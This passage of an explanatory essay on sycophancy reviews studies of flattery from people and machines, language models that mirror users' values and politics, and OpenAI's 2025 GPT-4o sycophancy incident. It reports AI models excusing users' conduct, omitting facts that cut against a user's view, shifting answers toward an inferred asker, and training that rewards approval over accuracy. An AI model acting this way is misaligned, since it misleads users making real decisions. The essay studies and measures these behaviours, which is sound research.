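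A milder form of the effect appears even when nobody behaves badly. In *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* (1999), Vonk asked 129 people to judge 20 behaviours. They gave less credit for likeable behaviour towards a superior than towards a subordinate.

But onlookers make mistakes too. In one of the slime experiments, observers saw a link between a person's behaviour and the other party's status when none existed, wrongly thinking the person had been more likeable to superiors. People seem to have a stereotype of the slimy subordinate and to apply it too readily, so an onlooker's suspicion is better treated as a reason to look for more evidence than as proof.

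Flattery can also damage the reputation of the person who falls for it. Rogers and colleagues ran seven main studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants, on leaders who grant favours to flatterers. Observers often concluded that the leader had been naive, and they thought the leader less competent and the organisation less fair. The effect on the leader's perceived warmth was mixed because granting a favour looks generous, and a leader the observers didn't yet know could even gain from it. Similarly, if the user lends a sibling money straight after a compliment, the user's spouse may be annoyed with both of them.

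Cavazza and Guidetti found an exception to onlookers' suspicion of flattery. In their first study, 63 Italian students read a speech by a fictitious candidate in a university election. In some versions, he said he had "always valued the students of this department", referring to either the readers' own department or the philosophy department. Students rated him higher when he flattered their own department than when he flattered nobody. His rating when he flattered the philosophy students fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either.

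That result came from only 63 students, so it is weak evidence by itself. In a second, larger study, a candidate for political office spoke to students or to farmers, and his flattery improved his standing with both the people he flattered and the onlookers. Suspicion of his motives did not explain the results. The researchers' explanation is that people who hear someone speak kindly of others assume the speaker is kind.

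This doesn't fit a simple rule that onlookers see through flattery, since everybody knows candidates want votes. Perhaps people expect a politician to be polite to an audience and read little into it. Or perhaps it matters that he praised a whole group in public rather than one person who was about to do him a favour.

### When the target has the power

The difference between targets and onlookers also shrinks when targets know that the other person depends on them. In *Poisoned Praise*, Kunstman, Fitzpatrick and Smith (2018) told students that they would work with a partner as boss, subordinate or equal. Bosses believed they controlled the raffle money and extra course credits on offer. Everyone wrote briefly about whether their personality was more like a cheetah, an elephant or a monkey, and then received warm praise for what they wrote. The partner did not exist, and the researchers excluded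 13 students who had realized this, leaving 121.

The students then rated possible reasons for the praise, some external, such as the partner wanting to be liked, and some internal, such as their own creativity. Bosses favored the external reasons more than subordinates or equals did. The more they discounted the praise, the more they saw bad traits in the partner, such as being fake. That link was fairly weak, though, and bosses saw as many good traits in the partner as everyone else did.

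A second experiment added neutral feedback. Students in the powerful role again discounted their partners' feedback, but this led them to think worse of the partner only when the feedback was praise. People with power may therefore be sceptical of most of what subordinates tell them, but they seem to think worse of a subordinate only when the comment looks like flattery.

So dependence can make the target suspicious only if the target is thinking about it. The boss in the experiment had just heard who controlled the rewards, but a sibling with $25,000 in the bank may not think of themselves as powerful.

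### Three relatives who agree

Suppose three relatives all tell the user that family comes first. The brother says it on the day he asks for $20,000. An aunt who once turned down a job abroad to nurse her mother says it, and wants nothing from the user. A cousin says it, but told another relative last month that everyone should look after themselves.

The brother depends on the user's decision and loses nothing by agreeing. The aunt has already lost something by holding her opinion, so it is hard to suspect her of making it up to please anyone. The cousin may want nothing in particular, and the user can't tell from a single conversation that he agrees with everybody. Only someone who has heard him talk to both relatives would notice.

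Dependence, cost and selectivity seem to matter mainly because they are clues to motive, and the experiments suggest that listeners care a great deal about motive. Being the target rather than an onlooker matters because it affects how willing a person is to look at those clues. The user and the user's spouse can both see the brother's compliment and his request, but only the user has a reason to want the compliment to be true.

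The evidence for these conditions comes from different kinds of behaviour. The finding about effort concerns choice of language, the slime effect concerns likeable behaviour in general, and the experiment with bosses concerns praise. Listeners who care about motive in all these cases probably also care about it when someone endorses their values. But the motive for agreeing about values may be harder to judge, because saying "family comes first" takes so little effort and most people who say it mean it.

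For an assistant, the clues are mostly missing or misleading. It agrees without visible effort, so it can't earn credit the way the man with the poor English presumably did. The user sees only one conversation and can't tell whether the assistant behaves like the aunt or the cousin. The user is also always the one being agreed with, so a user's report that an assistant seems trustworthy is weak evidence that it is. People who read many conversations side by side can better spot selective agreement, if they remember how readily observers suspect ingratiation where there is none.

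## Whether people recognise flattery from a machine

The brother who praises the user's loyalty wants to borrow $20,000. An assistant that offers the same praise isn't seeking a loan, so the user has less reason to suspect it. But most people also know that software can easily produce compliments, and they might ignore them. Researchers began testing how people react to flattery from computers long before computers could hold a conversation.

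### Early experiments with flattering computers

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. The computer gave one group sincere praise, another flattery, and the rest generic feedback. The flattered group knew that the compliments were unrelated to their performance. They still felt better than the generic-feedback group, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the computer. Their responses were similar to those of the sincerely praised group, although groups of about 14 are too small to rule out a difference.

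Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from computers has the same general effects as flattery from people. But they based the comparison on published studies of human flattery and did not include a group flattered by a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) point out that many experiments on social responses to computers lack a human comparison group. Those that include one have tended to find considerably weaker responses to computers.

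A more recent review of many experiments, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), found no significant difference in how much people trusted artificial and human partners. The evidence for equal trust was strong in people's behaviour but ambiguous in their own reports of trust. Even if people trust the two equally on average, flattery may work better from one than from the other.

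Later experiments made the 1997 result look less general. In *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes*, Lee (2008) had people play a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. Lee tested whether the effect of flattery depended on the participant's gender, the computer's apparent gender, and whether the computer used synthetic speech or text with a cartoon character.

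In *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers*, Lee (2010) tested two explanations for why people respond to flattery from a computer. They may see the machine as somewhat human, or they may react out of habit without thinking about what it is. If seeming human were the main reason, a human voice should make flattery more effective. In *How speech type and users’ cognitive style affect social responses to computers* (2010), however, flattery was no more effective in a recorded human voice than in a synthetic one.

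In Miura and Nittono's study, flattery from a computer made people calmer and more relaxed. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, it didn't make them think highly of the computer. They were also no more likely to accept its suggestions or to agree when it asked for help updating its database.

Early evidence suggests that a computer's flattery can improve people's mood, but the evidence that it changes what they do is weaker. The computers in that early research also had a limited stock of compliments. A modern assistant can base its praise on something the user said, such as that they drove four hours to help their brother move house.

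### Robots that adapt too much

Overaccommodation annoyed many nursing-home residents, but people may be more forgiving of machines. Giles and Gardikiotis describe a 2023 experiment by Edwards and colleagues in which social robots adapted either too much or too little to the person. People saw the robots that adapted too much as more accommodating and judged them more favourably. Giles and Gardikiotis suggest that adapting too much may at least look like effort, which would fit the Canadian experiment in which listeners rewarded a speaker for trying.

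This comparison suggests that users will penalise developers less for an assistant that adapts too much than for one that seems to ignore what they say. That gives developers who can't get the balance right a commercial reason to err towards too much adaptation, whether or not it helps anyone. The comparison doesn't show that people prefer too much adaptation to the right amount.

Machines can also adapt to people without their noticing. Live Science's *People Respond to Computer's Flattery* describes an experiment by Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee in which a computer-generated speaker copied the listener's head movements after a four-second delay. Listeners found the mimicking speaker more persuasive and did not realise it was copying them.

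Giles and Gardikiotis distinguish this covert adaptation from features users choose. A user who asks the assistant to be gentle about the brother knows why its next reply is gentle, but if the assistant has stored "values family" from an earlier chat without telling the user, they may think it reached the same view as theirs independently.

### Praise and agreement, varied separately

Most of these experiments concern praise or manner. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied an assistant's praise and its agreement separately, so their study is the most direct test so far of when agreement leads users to trust an assistant and when they see it as flattery.

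They recruited Americans online to discuss self-driving cars with an assistant built on GPT-4o, and analysed the results for 224 of them. They chose the topic because opinion was evenly divided. In a preliminary survey, 45% of people were positive about self-driving cars and 40% were negative. The chats lasted about six minutes on average.

Every version of the assistant began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. The adaptive version then emphasised only the benefits to supporters and only the risks to sceptics. The consistent version kept giving both sides whatever the participant thought. Half of each type were complimentary, with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other half were neutral and professional. Each participant talked to only one of the four combinations.

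Afterwards, participants rated how artificial and insincere the assistant seemed and whether it was pretending in order to please. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to get a perceived authenticity score from 1 to 7. They measured trust by how reliable and expert the assistant seemed, how emotionally attached participants felt to it, and whether they would use it again.

The average authenticity scores were:

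| | Moved to the participant's view | Gave both sides throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the complimentary assistant seem less authentic and the neutral one seem more authentic. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal at face value but look for a motive when two come together. For example, "What a devoted sibling you are, and you're absolutely right to lend it" may put the user on guard. "Lending is consistent with the priority you place on family" agrees just as much but sounds like analysis.

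The participants' comments fit this explanation. Twenty-six people who used the complimentary, adaptive assistant were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man who used the neutral, adaptive version also noticed that it agreed with him. It had been instructed to agree, but he attributed this to his own good points rather than its programming.

In Sun and Wang's statistical model, the combination of praise and agreement affected all three kinds of trust indirectly, through authenticity. But people rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, so we can't tell whether they trusted the assistant because it seemed authentic or the other way round. Agreement and praise also had separate effects. People were less irritated and looked for fewer flaws when the assistant agreed with them, and praise made it seem more like a person, which was associated with higher trust.

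This experiment supports only cautious conclusions. The interaction between praise and agreement explained only about 2% of the variation in authenticity. Participants barely noticed the difference in praise, rating the complimentary assistant 4.97 for warmth and friendliness and the neutral one 4.81 on a seven-point scale. The neutral assistant was also more formal, so formality may account for part of the result.

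The consistent assistant also never took a position. It gave everyone pros and cons, which is closer to reticence than to principled disagreement. The study doesn't show how people would have judged an assistant that said "I'd advise against it" and explained why. Some participants may have found the consistent assistant inauthentic because its neutral answers read like a leaflet.

Sun and Wang also found that 72.9% of people who talked to the neutral, adaptive assistant kept or strengthened their initial opinions, compared with 57.1% of those who talked to the neutral, consistent one. The difference is about eight people, and opinions did not change significantly overall. Still, it would be worrying if the kind of agreement that people find most authentic were also the most likely to entrench their existing views.

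### Sharing values with a machine

Few people's opinions about self-driving cars are central to their lives. There is less evidence on whether people trust a machine more when it shares their values, and much of it comes from simulations.

In *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025), researchers assigned values to pairs of language-model agents, had them talk, and asked them to rate each other. Agents with more similar values tended to report more trust and closeness, probably because the models learned this pattern from human writing about friendship. We can't infer from this how a human user would react to an assistant that says it also puts family first.

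*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) simulated a person on a dangerous mission with a robot that might weigh safety differently. When the risk was low, the simulated person trusted the robot even if their values differed. When the risk was high, a difference in values destroyed trust. Trust was also very low when both shared the same extreme caution, because the robot seemed overcautious even to a cautious partner.

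These results depend on the assumptions the researchers built into the simulation, but they suggest that a user may care a great deal about an assistant's values when the brother wants to borrow $20,000, and not care when he wants $20. This would be worth testing on people.

### What users notice

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested whether people notice sycophancy while working on a task. They asked 24 students new to machine learning to fix two faulty programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. One chatbot went along with the students' mistaken ideas about what was wrong, and the other corrected them. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was not significantly greater than zero.

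Yet the students' ratings of how helpful and reliable the chatbots were did not differ significantly. When interviewers asked about differences, only seven of the 24 described anything related to sycophancy. Five noticed something else, such as formatting or tone, and twelve noticed no difference. Some blamed themselves, including one student who thought the work had gone badly because their own questions were uninformed.

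The students did notice that the corrective chatbot offered more alternatives, and they felt they had improved more with it, but most didn't connect this with how readily the other chatbot had agreed with them. Someone asking about a loan to a brother would find the connection even harder to make, because the brother may take two years to default, whereas students can test a faulty program in seconds.

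A user can't watch the assistant advise the brother, but some users find other ways to check for flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines discussions from the second half of 2025 in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some people had given the chatbot bad business ideas to see whether it would object. Others had posed as a different person, put the same question to a rival system, or reworded a question and seen the answer reverse.

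These tests are sensible. The user could pose as the brother in a new chat, ask whether a sibling with $25,000 should lend him $20,000, and compare the replies. But people who post about flattery on a forum already suspect it, and few users are likely to run such a test before taking advice.

Motives are also harder to read in a machine. When an assistant agrees, the user may be right, training may have rewarded agreement, or the company may want customers to come back. The same reply could result from any of these. Asking the assistant doesn't settle it, because an assistant that tends to please the user may also describe its motives in a way that pleases them.

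### Telling users about it

An obvious remedy is to warn people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. One group saw no label, a second saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI, a third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning with a statement that such agreement can harm relationships and wellbeing.

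The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The warning about agreement lowered people's trust in the chatbot's moral qualities by 0.18 standard deviations, and their trust in its performance and sense of its objectivity by 0.11 each. But it did not reliably make them less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends. People who saw the warning felt just as understood and cared for as those who did not, which may be why the chatbot still influenced them.

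The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. People's belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 standard deviations, not much less than 0.11, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03. The safer conclusion is that the warnings had small effects on what people thought of the chatbot and perhaps none on what they thought of themselves. This resembles the result with the flattering shop leaflet, where people recognised that the flattery was insincere but still came to like the shop more.

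A general warning also leaves the user to work out when it applies. A user who reads "This chatbot may agree with you even when you are wrong" still doesn't know whether they are wrong about the brother. "You haven't told me what else he owes, so my agreement isn't worth much yet" is more useful because the user can respond by supplying the missing information.

### Can trust ratings test for good convergence?

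If people could recognise flattery from a machine, developers could simply try several ways of adapting to users, ask people how much they trusted the assistant, and keep the version with the highest score.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one model with no extra instructions and with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers to factual questions, the model ended up correct 82% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 60% with no extra instructions, and 9% when told to be strongly sycophantic.

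Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Trust averaged 3.73 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.26 for the ordinary one. Trust in the strongly sycophantic version did not differ significantly from trust in the ordinary one. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) likewise preferred and trusted sycophantic advice.

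The participants discussed opinions and never saw the factual test, so these results don't show that people knowingly chose wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, so participants may have liked the accuracy-first version less because it sounded cold.

Sun and Wang's scores suggest that the problem would remain even if developers got the tone right. The complimentary assistant that gave both sides, which is close to what supporters of steady values and an adaptable manner recommend, scored 4.03 for authenticity. The neutral assistant that told people only what supported their opinion scored 4.09. A developer choosing by these scores would have no reason to prefer the assistant that gave both sides.

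Trust ratings therefore can't be the test of good convergence. They can still help improve an assistant's wording when the substance of its replies stays the same. If two replies about the loan make the same recommendation and both mention the $5,000 that would be left, but users trust one much less, its wording probably needs work. Low ratings can also reveal gushing that people find fake. But finding out whether an assistant's agreement is deserved still requires comparing what it tells eager and reluctant lenders.

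## How far assistants mirror users' values, and when mirroring is sycophancy

Real conversations show how often an assistant repeats its users' values, but they are poorly suited to comparing what eager and reluctant lenders hear, because every user brings a different story. *Values in the Wild*, a study by Anthropic researchers, randomly sampled one week of conversations with Claude in February 2025, about nine in ten of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations in which Claude's replies relied heavily on interpretation.

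### How often Claude repeats a user's value

To protect users' privacy, Claude read these conversations in place of researchers. It listed the values on each side in labels of a few words, such as "efficiency" or "healthy boundaries". A user's value counted only if the user had stated it, but Claude's also counted if its recommendations implied it. In the loan case, "family comes first" would count as the user's value, but an unstated worry about money would not. The lists contained 3,307 different values for Claude and 2,483 for users.

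Claude also judged how each reply had treated the user's values:

| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of all the conversations | How often Claude expressed the same value |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 20.1% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 20.1% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 15.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 9.2% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 1.2% |

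In the other 35.7% of conversations, the user gave Claude no clear values to respond to. When the user did, Claude supported those values about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve.

The last column shows the rate of value mirroring. It is lower than one might expect from the amount of support, because the researchers counted a reply as mirroring only if the user and Claude expressed a value with the same label, and Claude often supported a value by expressing a different one. For example, users who valued competence tended to get replies that expressed accountability and humility.

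The values that Claude mirrored most were largely standards for doing work well. When a user expressed professionalism, Claude did too in 69.1% of conversations, and the figure for academic integrity was 60.5%. Writing a professional cover letter for a user who asks for one is not sycophancy. Some matches would occur by chance, since Claude expressed professionalism in 22.9% of all conversations. But the method probably misses some mirroring, because "family bonds" and "family loyalty" are different labels.

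The 1.2% mirroring rate for strong resistance is less informative than it looks, because Claude mostly resisted strongly when people wanted something harmful or against the rules, such as hacking techniques, and those requests contained little for it to mirror. Reframing was especially common in conversations about relationships and mental health, so someone asking about a loan to a brother was more likely to get that response.

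### Why a count of mirroring can't identify sycophancy

The researchers can't say how much of this mirroring was sycophantic, partly because their method doesn't record who raised a value first. If Claude suggests "healthy boundaries" and the user takes up the phrase, the result looks the same as if Claude had copied the user. They assume that users usually go first, which is reasonable but untested.

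The labels also don't reliably separate values Claude endorses from values in text it writes for users. If Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, "religious devotion" may count as one of Claude's values. When users asked for persuasive text, such as a social media post, the method often classed the reply as strong support for the user's values, although Claude was only doing the writing. Human reviewers checked 80 conversations and agreed with the method's judgements about support and resistance 90% of the time, but had trouble telling ordinary helpfulness from enthusiasm.

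More basically, a list of values leaves out the evidence, so it can't show whether the agreement was deserved. A reply that praises the user's loyalty and points out that they could be left with $5,000 may get the same labels as one that only praises the loyalty. To know whether Claude agreed *because* the user held a value, we would also have to know what it would have told a user who didn't hold it.

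Anthropic has since tried to measure sycophancy directly, in a 2026 study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, whose result the software developer Simon Willison quotes. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The classifier detected sycophantic behaviour in 9% of all the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

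This is much closer to what we want to know, and the figure for relationships is a bad sign for the user with the brother. But the classifier also evaluates only one conversation at a time, so it can detect that Claude dropped its objection when the user got annoyed but can't show whether Claude would have objected more firmly to somebody else.

### Three models in twenty languages

Anthropic's July 2026 study, which found Claude warmer in some languages than in others, also compares Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It covers 20 languages, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. The researchers reduced hundreds of values to four scales: deference to caution, warmth to rigour, depth to brevity, and candour to execution (giving a polished, confident answer). The first scale matters most for the loan because it contrasts accommodating what a person wants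 with guarding against risk.

Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.14 standard deviations towards deference, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.24 towards caution. A standard deviation measures how much conversations typically differ from the average, so these effects are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. The topic the user asks about makes far more difference than which of these models answers.

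Even so, the difference shows in how the models behave. Sonnet 4.6 more often affirmed users' ideas and matched their tone, while Opus 4.7 more often questioned false assumptions and warned of risks without being asked. Over many thousands of conversations about loans, that could affect a lot of money.

The researchers controlled for the values that users expressed, which makes the comparison fairer because Opus 4.7 might otherwise look cautious simply because cautious people choose it. But the control also removes most of the information about mirroring. If all three models copied every user's values to the same extent, the comparison would show no difference between them. The results therefore show how Claude's values vary among users who express the same values, but not how closely Claude follows a user who changes theirs.

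### What happens when the model knows the user

Experiments can answer that question better because a researcher can keep the request the same and change what the model knows about the person. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics such as coursework, budgeting and recipes.

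The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, each ending in a question such as "Was I wrong?" They adapted the accounts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, choosing cases in which the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no background, with two weeks of a student's conversation, and with a short "memory profile" drawn from that conversation.

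| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

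With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in about three-quarters of cases, up from under a third. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more effect than the facts about the student. That seems likely, because the full conversations contained at least as much information as the profiles and usually had much less effect.

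Some models became more sycophantic when the request was padded with conversations unrelated to the user. Sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. So part of the sycophancy that seems to come from giving a model information about the user may just come from the length of the conversation.

The students also rated how closely explanations of ten political topics, written with and without their conversations as background, reflected their own views. Background alone made no significant difference. The explanations moved towards a student's politics only to the extent that the model had inferred those politics correctly. For each one-point increase in accuracy on a five-point scale, the match rose by 0.20 points out of 4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

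These results suggest that a model can excuse someone's conduct without knowing anything about them, but has to know their values to mirror them. An assistant with a stored note that the user is devoted to family could do both. It might approve of the loan because it approves of most things, then justify its approval by citing the user's own values.

All five models are now at least a year old. Background had no significant effect on the newest, GPT-5.1, which is encouraging, but that model excused the user 41% of the time when given no background.

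### Political questions

Politics is convenient for this kind of test because pollsters have already recorded what each side thinks. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,540 questions from American opinion surveys and two shorter political questionnaires. On the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time, depending on the model.

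The researchers then added a sentence: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of answers closer to the Democrats' fell to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose to 85–93%. By the main measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left, probably in part because models that already lean left have little room to move further left.

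The models may have been accommodating an assumed asker even without the extra sentence. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time.

These shifts are hard to defend as serving the user's own values. The user in the loan case wants advice on what to do, and good advice depends on what they care about. But the imaginary Republican asked for the *model's* view, which shouldn't depend on who is asking. The best defense is that the models may have mistaken the sentence for an instruction to answer as a Republican would.

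An assistant can also mirror a user by leaving things out. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 450 policy dilemmas in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. Each dilemma came with a short, unchanging news item containing evidence for both sides. When the user added an opinion, the share of replies that omitted one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28%, and the share that treated one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% to 38%. This is the most worrying result for the loan case, where the sycophantic reply omits the $5,000.

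Fu and colleagues also gave the models the user's political label without any stated opinion. All 13 models moved towards the views they associated with that label. The models that followed labels most closely tended to follow stated opinions least. Kimi K2.5 shifted more than almost any other model in response to labels, but moved away from the opinions users stated. A test that used only stated opinions would have made it look independent of users' views.

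Other language models scored the replies in this study, and their scores matched human ratings only moderately well in a check of 100. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the direction of the results.

Users can reveal their values without stating them. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about contentious issues in the United States, Britain and Australia, changing only the politically loaded words. For example, a question might refer to "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The change reversed the model's position in 16.9% of question pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Someone who asks about "helping my brother out" rather than "bailing my brother out" may likewise get a different answer without mentioning family values.

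### Moral questions

On moral questions, researchers often compare a model's answers in different contexts. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares what models tell a user about the user's conduct with how they judge the same conduct when they aren't replying to that user. The models tended to soften or withhold criticism when replying to the user. Some softening is just tact, but a user who gets no judgment at all may assume the model approves.

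Models' verdicts also depend on who tells the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models mostly kept their verdicts after superficial edits to everyday dilemmas, but often changed them when the point of view changed. The user and the brother would describe the missed payments very differently, so each might get a sympathetic verdict.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats siding with whichever party to a dispute is asking as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation. A model that sides with the user may be right, but if it also sides with the opponent when the opponent asks, we can tell that it has contradicted itself without deciding who was right.

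But a model isn't always wrong to change its answer. Most sycophancy tests have one user push in one direction and count any change as giving in. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) criticises this approach and argues that sycophancy is the visible part of a broader process by which models revise their judgements. Its experiments vary how far a view lies from the model's own, who is said to hold it and how many others agree. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) applies the same social pressure in helpful and harmful directions. Both refinements are needed, because a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on many tests but be useless to a user who had just learnt that the brother had paid off his debts.

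### Why models agree

Some convergence seems to come from learning to predict text, before any training to please users. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models take over one speaker's part in dialogues from radio interviews, film scripts and everyday conversation. They compared each model's line with what the human had originally said. One measure was how closely a line matched the length of the line before it, calculated as 1 − |*a* − *b*| ÷ (*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the two lengths. Lines of 40 and 60 words score 1 − 20/100, or 0.8.

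In 62.5% of the comparisons, the models matched the length of what the previous speaker said significantly more closely than the humans had. In 79.2%, they reused more of the previous speaker's words. Models further trained to follow instructions, as assistants are, generally converged less than models that had only learnt to predict text, although they repeated more names. The study measured style, and its models were small by current standards, so it doesn't show whether values follow the same pattern.

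Training a model to express particular values can have side effects. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) studied eight open models from three families and 15 values, from empathy and honesty to deception. They used existing collections of paired replies in which a person or a model had marked one reply as better. For each value, they picked the pairs in which only one reply expressed it and trained the model to prefer that reply, even if the original judge had rejected it. They also instructed the trained model to express the value.

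In models that could already follow instructions, the instruction caused most of the increase in how often they expressed the chosen value. OLMo-2 Instruct, for example, expressed it in 2.7% of its answers at first, 3.9% after training alone, 53.8% with the instruction alone and 56.4% with both. Models also expressed related values, such as fairness in models trained for justice. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

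As a side effect, all 15 values led to more empathetic and validating language, averaged across the models. Even honesty did, though one might have expected the opposite. Arora and colleagues describe the models as more sycophantic, but that goes a little beyond their evidence. They measured validating language, which isn't always sycophantic ("that sounds really hard", for example). They do cite earlier experiments in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less accurate.

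The best-known cause of sycophancy is training on approval. Developers reward a model for replies that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so a model can become sycophantic without anyone intending it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) explains that the model learns to score well on usefulness as the raters judge it, even where that produces inaccurate or sycophantic answers.

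### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI accidentally provided the clearest example of sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025, flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

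OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and so on. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

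Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a candid reply about the loan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, the candid reply wins. If the two count equally, the candid reply gets 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours flattery. The flattering reply wins once the thumbs ratings make up more than 40% of the total. Below that point, a developer could keep increasing their weight and the candid reply would still win, which may be why small changes that look harmless separately can be harmful in combination.

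The thumbs-up is also a poor measure of advice in particular, because the user gives it on reading the reply, before finding out whether the brother makes his payments.

OpenAI had chances to catch the problem. The new version did well on its standard tests, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision and said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

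We would expect this if people trust and enjoy agreement without noticing that it is undeserved. Asking more users whether they liked the model would only have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake.

The company is our only source for the causes, and it called its findings an early assessment. It also reported that users' stored memories had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Jain and colleagues' results make it more plausible that stored memories worsen sycophancy.

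### The flipped-value test

A better test would give an assistant the same facts with opposite values and check which parts of the answer change. For the loan, a tester could write one message that gives the user's savings, the amount the brother wants, and the brother's income, debts and repayment record, then asks for a recommendation and the percentage chance that the brother will default. The tester would send it in 300 new chats, 100 with "family comes first for me", 100 with "my independence comes first" and 100 with neither.

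Here are invented results for two assistants:

| | Family first | No value stated | Independence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady assistant** | | | |
| Replies that advise lending the $20,000 | 55 | 35 | 10 |
| Average estimated chance of default | 40% | 41% | 40% |
| Replies that mention the $5,000 left over | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| **Sycophantic assistant** | | | |
| Replies that advise lending the $20,000 | 55 | 35 | 10 |
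| Average estimated chance of default | 25% | 40% | 52% |
| Replies that mention the $5,000 left over | 62 | 97 | 99 |

The two assistants recommend the loan equally often, and both recommend it far more often to the user who puts family first. There is nothing wrong with that, because the same expected loss of $8,000 can be worth bearing for one user but not the other.

The brother's chance of defaulting, however, does not depend on the user's priorities. The steady assistant gives everyone nearly the same estimate. The sycophantic one tells the user who puts family first that the expected loss is $5,000, and tells the user who puts independence first that it is $10,400. It tells both that the facts favour what they already wanted to do. Counting mirrored values might not distinguish the two assistants.

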